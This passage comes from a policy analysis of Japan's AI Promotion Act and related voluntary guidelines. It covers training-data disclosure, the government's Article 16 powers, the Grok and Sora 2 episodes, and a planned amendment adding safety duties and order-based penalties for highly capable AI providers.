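| Continuity | Plan in advance how to keep services running or restore them after a system failure | How much disruption the plan should allow for |
| Data holders | Keep in touch with holders of intellectual property about how the AI uses their data | How often, and with which of them |

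Some of these requests are fairly concrete. It is easy to check whether a company has a continuity plan, for example, and the provisional English translation even says that operators "shall" establish one. But the word does not create a duty, because the whole Guideline is voluntary. Whether a company has met other requests depends on several judgements. Businesses whose AI has a significant social impact are to "endeavor to consider and implement" measures towards a system that returns benefits to data holders. A developer could hold a few meetings on the subject, decide that no workable system exists yet, and claim to have followed the Guideline.

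On safety, the Guideline asks much less of developers than the EU Code does. It names some of the same dangers, such as cyberattacks, but does not ask developers to define an unacceptable level of risk, hold back a model that exceeds it, or report serious incidents. Testing appears in a footnote, which describes combining internal tests with independent external ones as desirable. The Guideline also asks developers to try to create watermarks and other ways of recognising AI-generated content, and to use them "as necessary".

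Under the Guideline, companies can handle governance by adapting the processes they already use for other IT systems, adopting the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or taking part in the Hiroshima AI Process's reporting framework, under which developers publish answers about how they manage risks. Twenty-four organisations had submitted answers by December 2025. A developer that already follows the EU Code's safety and security chapter would probably have little to add here, except on continuity and relations with data holders.

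The Guideline covers foreign companies that provide or use AI services in Japan, according to Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026). The interim report had given two reasons for covering them: foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, and rules that applied only to domestic companies would put those companies at a disadvantage. The panel suggested that officials could approach a foreign developer through its Japanese branch or representative, but the AI Promotion Act, unlike the EU AI Act, does not require foreign developers to have a representative.

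### How much must a developer reveal about training data?

Training data is a good test of the Guideline's wording because it is also the subject of a binding duty in the EU. The main text asks developers to ensure "explainability within reasonable limits" about where their training data comes from. A footnote makes three further points:

1. Developers will display the information, such as websites, that their AI used as the basis for its outputs.
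2. If someone requests disclosure of training data, it is "desirable to respond as much as possible".
3. If the data is a trade secret, or it is technically difficult to link an output to particular data, the developer is expected to first consider and discuss the matter sincerely.

Suppose a photographer asks a developer whether it trained an image model on her pictures. The developer could search its records and tell her. It could also reply that the composition of its training data is a trade secret, offer a meeting, and still decline to answer afterwards. Both responses are consistent with the Guideline, but ignoring her request would not be, because the developer would not have considered it.

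Even then, she could do little with the Guideline itself. It sets no deadline for a reply, requires no written reasons and names no office to review a refusal. Developers also do not have to publish anything about their training data in advance. The first point in the footnote concerns the sources of particular answers, and Clifford Chance offer references to websites as an example of compliance. A chatbot that links to the web pages it consulted would meet that request without revealing its training data.

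Providers in the EU, by contrast, must publish a summary of their training content. The photographer might not learn from it whether her own pictures were in the data. The Japanese request goes further in one respect because it covers individual works, but a developer can decline it.

The Cabinet Office's explanations of the bill give some idea of what the government regards as clearly wrong. One example of developing AI by "inappropriate methods" was a company training on a website it knows is pirated and taking no steps to stop its model from producing similar works. The example illustrates the principle in Article 3(4) that AI can harm people's rights if developed inappropriately. It does not prohibit such conduct, though Japan's copyright law may apply.

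### The AI Guidelines for Business give more detailed advice

A developer looking for practical instructions will find more in the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The ministries ask companies to use these non-binding guidelines as one of their references. The main text covers the aims and principles, and a long appendix gives examples of how to put them into practice.

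In these guidelines, unlike in the EU AI Act, a "provider" is a company that builds an AI system into a product or service. A company like OpenAI would be both a developer and a provider in Japan because it trains models and offers ChatGPT, so the advice for both roles would apply to it. Version 1.2 also clarifies that a developer's role continues after release, when it continues training a model to improve it or to keep its behaviour in line with human intentions and values.

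The ministries chose soft law because legislation takes time and AI changes quickly, and because detailed rules might inhibit innovation. They warn that a company may lose business if society considers its efforts inadequate, but they do not present this as a sanction.

The government wrote a separate guideline under Article 13, and the preface to version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business identifies it as such. The relationship between the AI Guidelines for Business and Article 13 has confused some readers, and the Cabinet Office's explanations may have contributed. In January 2025 the Cabinet Office mentioned the AI Guidelines for Business as existing guidelines for all sectors and added that new ones could also count as guidelines under Article 13, which could suggest that the existing text would become the Article 13 guideline.

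The Japanese Guideline has some priority as a matter of policy, because it commits the government to revising other domestic AI guidelines to be consistent with it. If the ministries' guidelines seemed to conflict with it, a developer could expect the ministries to revise them, but neither text would be legally binding in the meantime.

### The intellectual property code and "comply or explain"

The government's newest text goes further on training data. Its full title translates roughly as the Principle Code on Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency for the Appropriate Use of Generative AI. The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters published it on 25 August 2026, according to a National Diet Library notice, so descriptions of it as a draft are out of date.

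The code covers companies that develop generative AI systems or provide services based on them, including overseas companies that serve Japan. Companies that accept all or part of it notify the government and describe on their websites how they train their models, what types of data they use and how they collect it, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* reports on the draft that an expert panel had approved a week earlier, under which companies should also give an overview of their web crawlers and avoid collecting data from pirate sites.

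Developers should also answer some questions from individuals. For example, a manga artist preparing to sue over AI-generated pictures online that resemble her work could ask whether the developer trained on that work. People who use an AI to create something could ask whether the training data included works similar to what they made. The code does not require developers to disclose trade secrets or sensitive security information.

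The method is "comply or explain", familiar from corporate governance codes. A company that does not follow one of the principles gives its reasons, and the government publishes a list of the companies that have filed. In seminar slides on the August draft, the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe pointed out that a company with no system for answering questions had to explain both that it had none and when it would have one. Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan's AI code puts 'explain' to the test*, found that the final version defines more clearly what companies should disclose and what counts as an explanation.

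*生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that five companies filed on 26 October 2026, the day filing opened, including Google and the Japanese developer SB Intuitions. Google and ABEJA, another of the five, said they would not answer rightsholders' questions about whether they had used particular web addresses. The office that receives the filings does not vet them, but anyone can read the companies' disclosures.

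This early experience suggests that the code will produce more general information than the Japanese Guideline but may not help individual rightsholders much. A company can appear on the government's list while declining the request that matters most to rightsholders. Publishing its reasons exposes it to criticism, and readers can compare it with competitors that do answer. That pressure only affects companies that file, because a company that ignores the code faces no penalty and has no explanation on record to criticise.

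"Comply or explain" resembles the EU's choice between following the Code and showing alternative adequate means of compliance, but in Japan no authority decides whether an explanation is good enough.

The code's link to the AI Promotion Act is loose. Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* describes the code as based on the Act, but an earlier draft stated only that it took the Act's purpose into account. In January 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, asked the government to specify which article the code rested on. The answer would matter to someone trying to derive a duty from the code, but even a link to Article 13 would not make it binding, for the same reasons that the Japanese Guideline is not. Officials called the code soft law when they presented revisions in August 2026, according to the minutes of the AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2026), the expert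 panel on intellectual property in the age of AI.

### Why Japan left out penalties

The reasons are in the Cabinet Office's interim report of February 2025. The panel behind it met seven times from August 2024 and heard from Google, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, Meta and several Japanese companies, as well as academics and the city of Kobe. The panel concluded that the law should regulate only problems that businesses cannot be expected to deal with voluntarily.

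The panel accepted that penalties make rules more effective, because an authority can compel compliance. But it thought penalties could hold back the field being regulated. The law also has to define punishable conduct clearly, which takes time and makes the rules harder to adapt when the technology changes. Guidelines are quicker to revise and do less harm to innovation, although the government may have to rely on companies' goodwill.

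The panel also feared that new regulation would make Japanese companies more hesitant than necessary about research and new services. It described these companies as generally very conscious of legal compliance. Japan was already behind in using AI. According to government figures in the report, 9.1% of individuals in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China.

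Existing laws were another reason. The panel listed the risks of AI beside the laws that already covered them, and cited criminal cases in which people had used AI to create a computer virus, make sexual deepfakes or commit fraud. It wanted ministries to use these laws first and add new ones only for interests that really needed protection.

The panel argued that, even without penalties, writing companies' duties or responsibilities into a statute would influence their behaviour, including that of foreign companies. This probably explains why Article 7 unusually combines a strict verb, "must", with no sanction.

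The interim report also contains much of the case against this approach. In an international survey it cited, 77% of respondents in Japan thought AI needed regulation. Only 13% thought current rules and laws were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share among the 17 countries surveyed. In another survey of 4,000 people, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against the misuse of AI. Both results make it harder to argue that regulation would discourage the use of AI, although neither shows that people wanted fines for developers in particular. Some people may avoid AI because they think nobody is supervising it. In a third survey, 22% of people who were undecided about generative AI or did not want to use it said proper monitoring and auditing would make them want to.

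A second difficulty is that the panel's argument about law-abiding companies was about Japanese ones. The panel recognised that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan and that it can be harder to make them comply. A developer with no office in Japan has less reason to worry about its reputation with Japanese officials. A penalty would not fully solve this, because Japan might struggle to collect a fine abroad, but a request for voluntary cooperation is even weaker.

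Existing laws also left a gap. In its list of risks, the panel wrote "none" under applicable laws for humans losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most tasks as well as people). The panel said the government should consider new rules if risks emerged that the existing framework could not handle. Waiting until a risk like this has clearly emerged could be too late, which is a reason to impose at least some duties beforehand.

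The panel's case was strongest for the many businesses that use AI in ordinary ways, since existing laws apply to them and they could well have been too cautious. It was weaker for the few, mostly foreign companies that develop the most capable models. Limiting penalties to those companies would have avoided much of the harm the panel feared.

The Act has no penalties, but the government left room to change that. A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and social and economic changes, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The Cabinet Office said in January 2025 that these could include legislation if new risks appeared or seemed likely to appear. In keeping with this approach, the amendment outline of November 2026 would add orders and penalties for some providers.

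## What can the Japanese government do now when a developer ignores the guidelines?

The government can ask a developer questions, study harm that its AI has caused, and advise the developer to change. It cannot compel an answer or punish a refusal, because the AI Promotion Act does not provide for orders or penalties. The government has publicly pressed at least two foreign companies, OpenAI over the video generator Sora 2 and X over the chatbot Grok, but it is hard to show that either changed its product because of Japan.

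### Article 16 step by step

The government's main powers are in Article 16, which does not mention the guidelines, so a developer that departs from the Japanese Guideline does not trigger any procedure. The article names no supervisor comparable to the EU's AI Office. It gives the task to "the national government", and the Cabinet Office has taken the lead in the best-known cases.

Suppose a developer ignores the Guideline's request to assess misuse and releases an image model that readily makes fake nude pictures of real people. The government could take four steps.

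1. **Collect information.** The government gathers information on how people develop and use AI, in Japan and abroad. Japan's Cabinet Office had questionnaire surveys in mind when it drafted this part. Officials could ask the developer about its safeguards before anyone has come to harm. If it does not answer, they have to rely on what they can learn from users, researchers and other companies.
2. **Analyse the case.** Once someone has infringed people's rights by developing or using AI for a wrongful purpose or in an inappropriate way, the government analyses what happened and considers countermeasures. It can send the developer detailed questions, but the Act gives it no power to enter offices, demand documents or test the model. If the developer stays silent, the analysis goes ahead without its evidence.
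3. **Give guidance, advice or information.** The government could advise the developer to block requests for nude pictures of real people, for example. If the developer ignores the advice, officials can repeat it or make it more specific.
4. **Take "other necessary measures".** This phrase looks open-ended, but it cannot support a fine or a ban, because Japanese authorities need a clear basis in statute to impose those. The Cabinet Office expected the measures under Article 16 to include public warnings, changes to its own policies for promoting AI, and reviews of existing rules. None of these depends on the developer's cooperation.

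The second step comes late for some risks. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office convened a working group of seven experts, chaired by Joji Shishido of the University of Tokyo, to review the law. One member pointed out that Article 16 presupposes an actual infringement of rights, and asked whether the government could require reports when an infringement was only feared. The remark is in the minutes of the first meeting, which do not name the speakers, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

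The member's reading fits the part of Article 16 on analysing cases. But the article also covers general information-gathering and "other research and studies", which do not require anyone to have suffered harm. Officials could therefore ask a developer today whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer can decline to answer, because breaching Article 7's duty to cooperate carries no penalty, and this is a bigger obstacle than the wording on infringement.

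### Requests from the AI Strategic Headquarters

Separately, the AI Strategic Headquarters may request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and other public bodies under the first paragraph of Article 25. Under the second paragraph, it may make the same requests of anyone else, including private companies, if it finds this "particularly necessary".

Since the Prime Minister chairs the Headquarters, such a request could carry political weight, but it would have little legal force. In the English version by Japanese Law Translation, the Headquarters "may request" cooperation from public bodies but only "may ask for" it from others. The Japanese text also uses a softer verb for private parties. A developer that declines faces no penalty under this article either.

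The Cabinet Office's notes on the bill describe Article 25(2) as providing for hearings with outside experts, whose knowledge the Headquarters could use in its work. The Cabinet Office did not design it for investigating companies. Japan's basic laws on intellectual property and on ocean policy already had similar provisions. The Headquarters could use the paragraph to invite a developer to explain how it tests its models, but Article 16 is the more natural basis for questions about a particular incident.

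### What administrative guidance can achieve

Guidance or advice to a named developer under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act is administrative guidance, so Article 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act applies. The developer may decline, and officials must not treat it worse for doing so. The AI Promotion Act also requires the government to promote shared computing facilities for researchers and companies. Officials would break the law, for example, if they excluded a developer from such a facility because it had declined their advice on safety testing.

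This protection covers only the refusal itself. If the developer's product breaks another law, such as the one on personal data, the authority responsible for that law can still use its powers.

Article 35 of the Administrative Procedure Act also requires officials giving guidance to make clear what they want, why, and who is responsible for the guidance. If the guidance is oral, the developer can normally get it in writing on request. A written version helps a company that wants to comply but received only a vague telephone call, and makes it easier to show later what the government asked for.

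Article 3 of the Administrative Procedure Act exempts guidance from these rules if its direct purpose is to collect information that officials need for their work. Written questions to a developer would probably fall under this exemption, so the ban on treating a developer worse for not following guidance would not formally apply if it left them unanswered. But neither the exemption nor the AI Promotion Act gives officials the power to penalize a developer for not answering.

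Businesses "must cooperate" under Article 7 of the AI Promotion Act, but guidance is generally voluntary. The better reading is that a developer should take a request seriously but may still refuse it. Article 16 uses the ordinary terms for guidance and advice, and the legislature gave no sign that it wanted them to mean something stricter here. For that reason, it is a weak argument that the Act overrides the general rule for AI companies because it is newer and more specific.

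Guidance can still work when a company deals with the same ministry year after year. In a *Risk Sciences* review, Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo argue that Japan's tradition of administrative guidance, companies' concern for compliance and reputation, and close ties between ministries and organised business turn voluntary guidelines into real constraints. KeAi Publishing summarises the review in *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*.

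### Can the government name a company?

The text of the AI Promotion Act does not mention publishing the names of offending companies, though some descriptions of the Act include this sanction. When the cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025, Jiji Press reported that it contained a provision for naming companies where necessary. The lawyer Akira Komatsu, in Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, also writes that the government may disclose the name of a company that violates its obligations. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) disagrees, writing that naming uncooperative companies had come up in policy discussions but that "there is no formal mechanism yet for it".

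Oh-Ebashi's account fits the text better. Article 16 refers only to guidance, advice, information and other necessary measures, and this wording did not change between the Cabinet Office's January 2025 draft and the Act as passed. The provision Jiji Press described is therefore almost certainly the general reference to other necessary measures. The Cabinet Office's notes on the article mention public warnings about cases that might infringe people's rights, but not the naming of companies.

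The government does not appear to have published a detailed legal argument for naming. It could most plausibly rely on its task of providing information, because Article 16 lets it inform the public as well as companies. For example, a warning about an app that leaks users' photographs would be of little use without the app's name.

Naming a company to punish it for declining guidance is harder to defend, because Article 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act forbids treating a company worse for that reason. Other laws expressly allow this kind of publicity. Article 30 of Japan's Equal Employment Opportunity Act, for instance, lets the labour minister publish that an employer has ignored a recommendation. The AI Promotion Act has no such article. A developer named as punishment would have a reasonable case that officials had exceeded their powers, but its reputation would already be damaged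 by the time a court agreed.

No public evidence shows that the government has formally named a company under Article 16. The working group wrote in November 2026 that some providers had failed to cooperate, but it did not name them. Ministers can still achieve much the same result by naming a company when they answer questions at a press conference, as happened to X in January 2026.

### X and the Grok images

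In early January 2026, users of X were prompting Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The order of events matters for judging what Japan's request achieved.

- **2 January.** The French government accused Grok of generating "clearly illegal" sexual content and flagged a possible breach of the EU's Digital Services Act, Claims Journal (2026) reported.
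- **By 8 January.** Governments including those of the United Kingdom, France and India had announced investigations, according to ITIF's *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* (2026).
- **14 January.** xAI announced that it had changed Grok to stop users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, such as bikinis.
- **16 January.** Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister for AI strategy, announced that the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements and that X had not responded. Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) carried the announcement the same day.

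The Cabinet Office had also sent X written questions about how it prevents deepfakes and other images that violate people's privacy, intellectual property or control over their likeness, according to The Straits Times' *Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny from Japan over sexualised images*. It wanted X to report how it planned to address the problem. If nothing improved, the government might issue guidance under the AI Promotion Act, according to a Kyodo News report carried by Bernama (2026). The January request therefore seems to have come before any formal guidance.

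Onoda also said that the government would examine all options, "including legal measures". The AI Promotion Act offers no measure stronger than guidance, so any such measures would have to come from other laws or new legislation. The Cabinet Office was already trying to coordinate with the Justice Ministry, the National Police Agency and the communications ministry.

X does not appear to have published an answer to the questions, though it may have replied privately after 16 January. The government does not appear to have issued the guidance it mentioned. On the public record, it has only made a request and sent a list of questions.

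xAI's changes probably owed more to pressure elsewhere. France had acted almost two weeks before Onoda spoke, and xAI announced its main restriction two days before. By then Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok, a step that Japan's AI Promotion Act does not allow. Canada, California and the EU were also investigating. The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reports xAI's announcement alongside Onoda's remarks but does not link the two.

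Japan may have contributed to xAI's changes. It is X's biggest overseas market, and X could have received the Cabinet Office's request before 14 January, since the news reports do not give the date of the request. But the changes did not fully meet the Japanese government's request. Onoda complained after the announcement that people could still create such images.

### OpenAI and Sora 2

The dispute over Sora 2 was an earlier test. OpenAI released the app at the end of September 2025. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the AI Promotion Act had come fully into force about a month before. Users were soon making videos with well-known anime characters. In October, Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for AI strategy, told reporters that the Cabinet Office had asked OpenAI not to do anything that could infringe copyright.

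OpenAI had already announced on 3 October that it would give rightsholders more control over how users generate their characters. American film studios were also complaining. As with Grok, the Japanese request was one of several pressures on the company, and the timing does not show that it was decisive.

The change did not satisfy Japanese publishers. Later that year, 17 of them, including Kodansha, denounced Sora 2 and warned of legal action, according to CoinGeek's *Japan weighs strict AI rules as copyright fears mount*. They argued that OpenAI had trained the model on their works without permission. The government could have analysed this complaint under Article 16, since copyright infringement is one of the harms the Act lists in its basic principles. It does not appear to have published an analysis.

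In both cases the government publicly asked for a change, and the company made some changes, though outsiders cannot fully separate its reasons for making them. The government did not publish findings about what had gone wrong in either case. Article 16 does not require it to, so a developer can go through the whole procedure without the public learning the result.

### Some providers did not cooperate

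The clearest official evidence on how Article 16 works comes from the working group's draft conclusions of 18 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, the group wrote that the government had carried out investigations under the article and that some providers had not cooperated. The draft does not identify the providers or the investigations, or state how many companies the government approached, so it is unclear how common non-cooperation was.

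The draft also does not state that the providers were foreign, and a Japanese company could have been among them. X was silent in January, but it may not be one of the cases if it answered later or if the Cabinet Office did not treat its questions to X as an Article 16 investigation.

At the working group's first meeting, on 28 October, one member had said that voluntary collection of information worked in some areas and not in others. Another view was that it may be time to require some disclosures by law. According to CoinGeek, a panel of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had similarly found earlier in 2026 that weak enforcement makes it difficult to act against companies that ignore requests for information.

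Companies also left written government questions unanswered before the AI Promotion Act. While studying online disinformation, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications sent additional questions, some of them about generative AI, to Google, Meta, TikTok, Microsoft and X. In its compilation of the answers, the ministry noted that some companies had not submitted theirs. Those answers may only have been late, and the episode concerns social media policy more than AI development, but it shows that officials knew getting answers from large platforms could be difficult.

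### How far does reputation replace penalties?

A company operating in Japan has reason to comply voluntarily, since it has a reputation to protect and a large market to keep. Oh-Ebashi advises global companies that the guidelines, though not binding, can significantly affect a company's public image. The explanation in the *Risk Sciences* review is also plausible, particularly for Japanese companies, because a firm that needs a ministry's goodwill for its next project has a reason to answer the ministry's questions about the current one.

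We have little direct evidence of how well this works for AI. No published survey appears to measure how many developers follow the Japanese Guideline, or whether they changed their practices because of it. The review reports that personal use of generative AI in Japan rose sharply after the Act passed and that companies' trial use approached international levels, but those figures measure AI use, not whether developers follow the Guideline.

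Participation in related schemes, such as the Hiroshima AI Process's reporting framework and the intellectual property code, is only a partial substitute. Companies chose whether to take part, so the filings provide little information about those that didn't.

Foreign developers sometimes cooperate with the Japanese government. On 11 November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sent representatives to a hearing of the working group, as did three Japanese companies. But the hearing was about a law that might bind them, so they had an obvious interest in attending. A company has less incentive to answer questions about a failure of its own product, because the answers could embarrass it or help someone sue it.

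At the hearing, Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary called developers' own efforts insufficient and supported clear rules for the most advanced models, 日本時事新聞 reported. SB Intuitions asked the government to limit any reporting duty to what is necessary and to make the rules work equally for services from abroad. It warned that the burden would otherwise fall on companies that take precautions in Japan. Voluntary guidelines create a similar problem because a developer that follows them has costs that a competitor can avoid by ignoring them. Both companies had commercial interests in the outcome, so their statements are better evidence of how developers see the incentives than of how many developers comply.

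Market access also gives the government limited leverage. Japan's importance to X gave the company a commercial reason to listen, but the government could not use the AI Promotion Act to close that market. X could lose Japanese users or advertisers only if they chose to leave. Japanese companies are in the same legal position, though many have more to lose from a poor relationship with officials.

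The argument from reputation is most convincing for domestic companies and for problems that users can see, such as offensive images. It is least convincing for dangers that only the developer knows about, because these do not hurt its reputation until they become public. The *Risk Sciences* review credits Japan's approach with real successes but cautions that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare, high-impact events. To guard against such events, the government would need information before any harm occurs, and under Article 16 a developer can decline to provide it.

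## Would the planned amendment make Japan's guidelines enforceable?

The planned amendment would not make Japan's existing guidelines enforceable. It would add duties to the AI Promotion Act for a few companies that offer very capable AI services, and leave the technical detail to government guidelines. Those guidelines could determine in practice what the binding duties require.

The planned amendment is still only the outline of a bill, which the panel presented on 27 November 2026. The government still has to consult the public and send a bill to the Diet in 2027. It also wants to agree on the plan with the ruling coalition parties, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*. Until an amendment takes effect, developers can still decline requests under Article 16.

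The outline followed the Cabinet Office working group's draft of 18 November, which 日本時事新聞 quotes at length. The main points seem to be the same in both, but some details may have changed.

### The argument for penalties

In April 2026 a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党) drafted a proposal on penalties. The subcommittee said that deepfakes and copyright infringement had become real problems but that the government had little means of making companies report on them, according to Asia Today, which cited the Yomiuri newspaper. It wanted the government to consider penalizing companies that do not answer and to investigate those that repeatedly generate infringing content.

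It also pointed out that the EU can penalise companies for withholding information. It feared that Japan, without similar penalties, would find it harder than other countries to get information from the same companies. This fear is reasonable, because a developer that receives questions from both the EU and Japan has a legal reason to answer the EU first. The working group admitted that some providers had not cooperated under Article 16, which also supports the argument, though it does not show that those providers gave the EU more information.

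The subcommittee's white paper of 19 May, 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), calls for a shift from debating how strict regulation should be to designing trust. 日本時事新聞 reported that Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the working group at its first meeting in October that debating whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. One member added that existing industry-specific laws mostly cover the use of AI, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules.

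By November the government was focusing on different dangers from those in the party's proposal. The Korean broadcaster SBS, citing the Mainichi newspaper, reported that the government wanted to be able to punish uncooperative providers if a powerful AI got out of control or someone used it for cyberterrorism. The working group did not want to regulate AI development and use in general, and saw no need to change Japan's basic policy of promoting AI.

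### Which services the new duties would cover

A service would have to be highly capable and have enough users in Japan to pose a risk there, according to Infobae, which takes most of its account of the outline from the website Startup Fortune. The outline sets no threshold for capability or number of users.

The computing power used in training is one possible measure of capability. The working group looked at the EU's figure of 10^25 operations and the 10^26 in some American state laws, including California's. One member objected that the amount of computing needed for a given capability will fall over time, so the law would also need a measure of what models can do. The working group also considered leaving out services that pose little risk by design, such as those that do only one specialised task.

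Foreign providers would have the same duties as Japanese ones. In the November draft, the working group wrote that the rules should apply to them "as a matter of course" if people in Japan use their services to a certain extent. The outline would exclude services that have no intended users in Japan and no other link to the country.

A travel agency that adds OpenAI's model to its booking site would probably not have the full duties. The working group thought it made more sense for the company supplying the AI to take the safety measures, and it advised caution about placing the same duties on businesses that only add an AI to their services when the law already covers that AI's safety.

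The amendment's effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is less clear. The working group's draft is about companies that provide AI services, and a developer that only publishes weights might not count as one. Members had raised the problem of open-weight models whose developers nobody can identify, but press accounts of the outline do not describe a solution.

The outline does not name any companies. Jiji Press wrote that the panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Seoul Economic Daily, which Infobae cites, added Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

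### What providers would have to do

The amendment would require providers to take measures to keep their services safe, including blocking answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. Seoul Economic Daily reported that providers would also have to check the identity or attributes of people who use AI that has strong hacking abilities. Kyodo News, as relayed by the Chinese site ITHome, described the amendment as a response to threats such as AI behaving in unexpected ways.

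Providers would also have to tell the government when they detect serious harm or a concrete risk of it. This would be a large change from Article 16, which leaves such disclosures to the developer.

The deadline for these reports has not yet been decided. As reference points, the outline cites the 15 days that California usually allows and the 72 hours in laws due to take effect in New York and Illinois in 2027. Signatories of the EU Code have 2 to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm.

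### Recommendation, order, penalty

If a model gave users working instructions for attacking a power company's network, the government would first recommend a correction, such as a stronger filter. If the provider ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, the government could order it to act. The provider would risk a penalty only if it disobeyed the order. It could separately face a penalty for refusing a government demand for information.

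The weak filter would not itself lead to a penalty, because the outline rules out direct penalties for what companies do or fail to do in AI research and use. The EU's approach is stricter, because the Commission can fine a provider of a model with systemic risk for inadequate safeguards without first ordering it to improve them. In both systems, however, the provider would have a legal duty from the start, so a Japanese provider with a weak filter would be breaking the law before it received a recommendation or could face a penalty.

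In the draft of 18 November, the working group proposed penalties for disobeying orders and for breaching the reporting duty, which could include failing to report an incident unprompted. Accounts of the 27 November outline mention only penalties tied to orders and demands for information. If the final bill matches those accounts, a provider that did not report a dangerous incident would face no penalty until officials asked about it, and they might never learn that it had happened.

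The sequence could also be slow in an emergency. At the October meeting, members raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties when public safety is at risk, but press accounts of the outline describe neither.

Japan's data protection law long worked in much the same way. According to Mondaq's *Amendments To The Act On The Protection Of Personal Information Promulgated*, the regulator could not impose monetary sanctions directly, and criminal penalties applied only to companies that continued a breach after receiving an order. In July 2026 the Diet decided to add surcharges, which let the regulator take the money a company receives from certain serious violations. The AI Promotion Act would thus start with the approach of issuing an order first, just as lawmakers were supplementing that approach in data protection.

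### Reported penalties that are not in the outline

Nikkei reported that fines could reach ¥100 million, or about $627,000. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, adds that individuals could face up to a year in prison, and presents both penalties as part of the proposal. But Infobae reports that the outline sets no amount for fines, and press descriptions of its text mention no prison term.

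| Subject | The outline, as the press describes it | What some reports add |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | No amount; other Japanese digital laws should guide the level | Up to ¥100 million (Nikkei) |
| Prison | No term mentioned | Up to one year for individuals (Faisal) |
| On-site inspections | The government should examine whether it needs this power; if so, it should limit the power and protect trade secrets | Possible for companies with weak safeguards (Nikkei) |

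The reported figures are not in the outline, but they are plausible. Before the 2026 amendment, the data protection law had the same maximum penalties for disobeying an order: a year in prison for an individual and ¥100 million for a company. Officials could easily arrive at these figures if they follow other digital laws.

A fine of ¥100 million would be lower than California's $1 million maximum and far lower than the EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover. The largest AI developers could easily pay it. They would probably care more about becoming known for defying a government order on safety.

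The government might be able to study models without inspections, through Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body that already evaluates AI models and could carry out technical investigations under the outline. The working group wanted the law itself to expand AISI's role. But unless AISI had the power to inspect models, or at least to demand access to them, it would be limited to public versions and whatever the provider chose to share.

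### How a guideline could define a binding duty

The outline leaves technical detail to guidelines so that the government can update the detail as quickly as the models change. The statute would require safety measures, and a guideline would explain which ones. How binding the guideline would be depends on the wording of the bill, which the government has not published.

The bill could require providers to take "the measures set out in the guidelines". The guidelines would then be part of the law in substance, and a provider that departed from them would breach its duty. Japan already has official texts of this kind. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the education ministry's course of study for high schools, which sets out what they teach, has legal force.

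Alternatively, the bill could require "necessary measures" and let the government publish guidelines on what it considers necessary. These guidelines would not themselves be binding, but officials would use them to decide when to make a recommendation, so most providers would follow them unless they had a good reason not to.

Suppose that, under a guideline, providers should filter out answers about making viruses more dangerous. One provider instead removes the relevant material from its training data, and its tests show that the model cannot help with the task. The provider has breached its duty under the first wording, but under the second, officials have to judge whether its method is good enough.

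In either case, the government would have to start with a recommendation. The provider could reply that its own method is at least as safe, and that might count as a valid reason for not following the recommendation. If so, this option would resemble the "alternative adequate means" open to providers that do not follow the EU Code, but press accounts of the planned amendment do not mention an express right to choose another method.

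The second wording would bring the Japanese guidelines close to the Code. Both would be non-binding texts that explain a binding duty, and authorities would consider them when judging companies. A Japanese provider might be worse off in one respect, because the EU AI Act lets providers rely on the Code to show compliance, while press accounts describe no similar benefit for companies that follow the Japanese guidelines. The first wording would give the guidelines more legal force than the Code, which providers can refuse without breaking the law.

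If the guidelines became enforceable, it would matter more who writes them. Independent experts drafted the EU Code. In Japan, the Diet would vote on the duty, but the government could later rewrite the guidelines without the Diet's approval. The Administrative Procedure Act offers some protection, since it normally requires at least 30 days of public comment on the standards officials use when issuing orders against companies.

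An expert group is revising the section on risks in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, and has moved from a list of risks to a draft classification and basic principles. According to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026), the secretariat kept its explanatory documents confidential at all three meetings since August. This may be acceptable for voluntary advice, but it would be harder to justify for a text that determines whether a company has broken the law.

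### Which guidelines would stay voluntary

Japan's guidelines would remain voluntary for most companies and most risks. At its 11 November meeting, the working group sorted cases by the AI's capability and the type of risk. It saw a strong need for binding rules only where a highly capable AI poses one of the specified risks.

| | Specified risks, such as help with cyberattacks | Other risks, such as bias |
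|---|---|---|
| **Highly capable AI** | New binding duties | Existing laws and guidelines |
| **Other AI** | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

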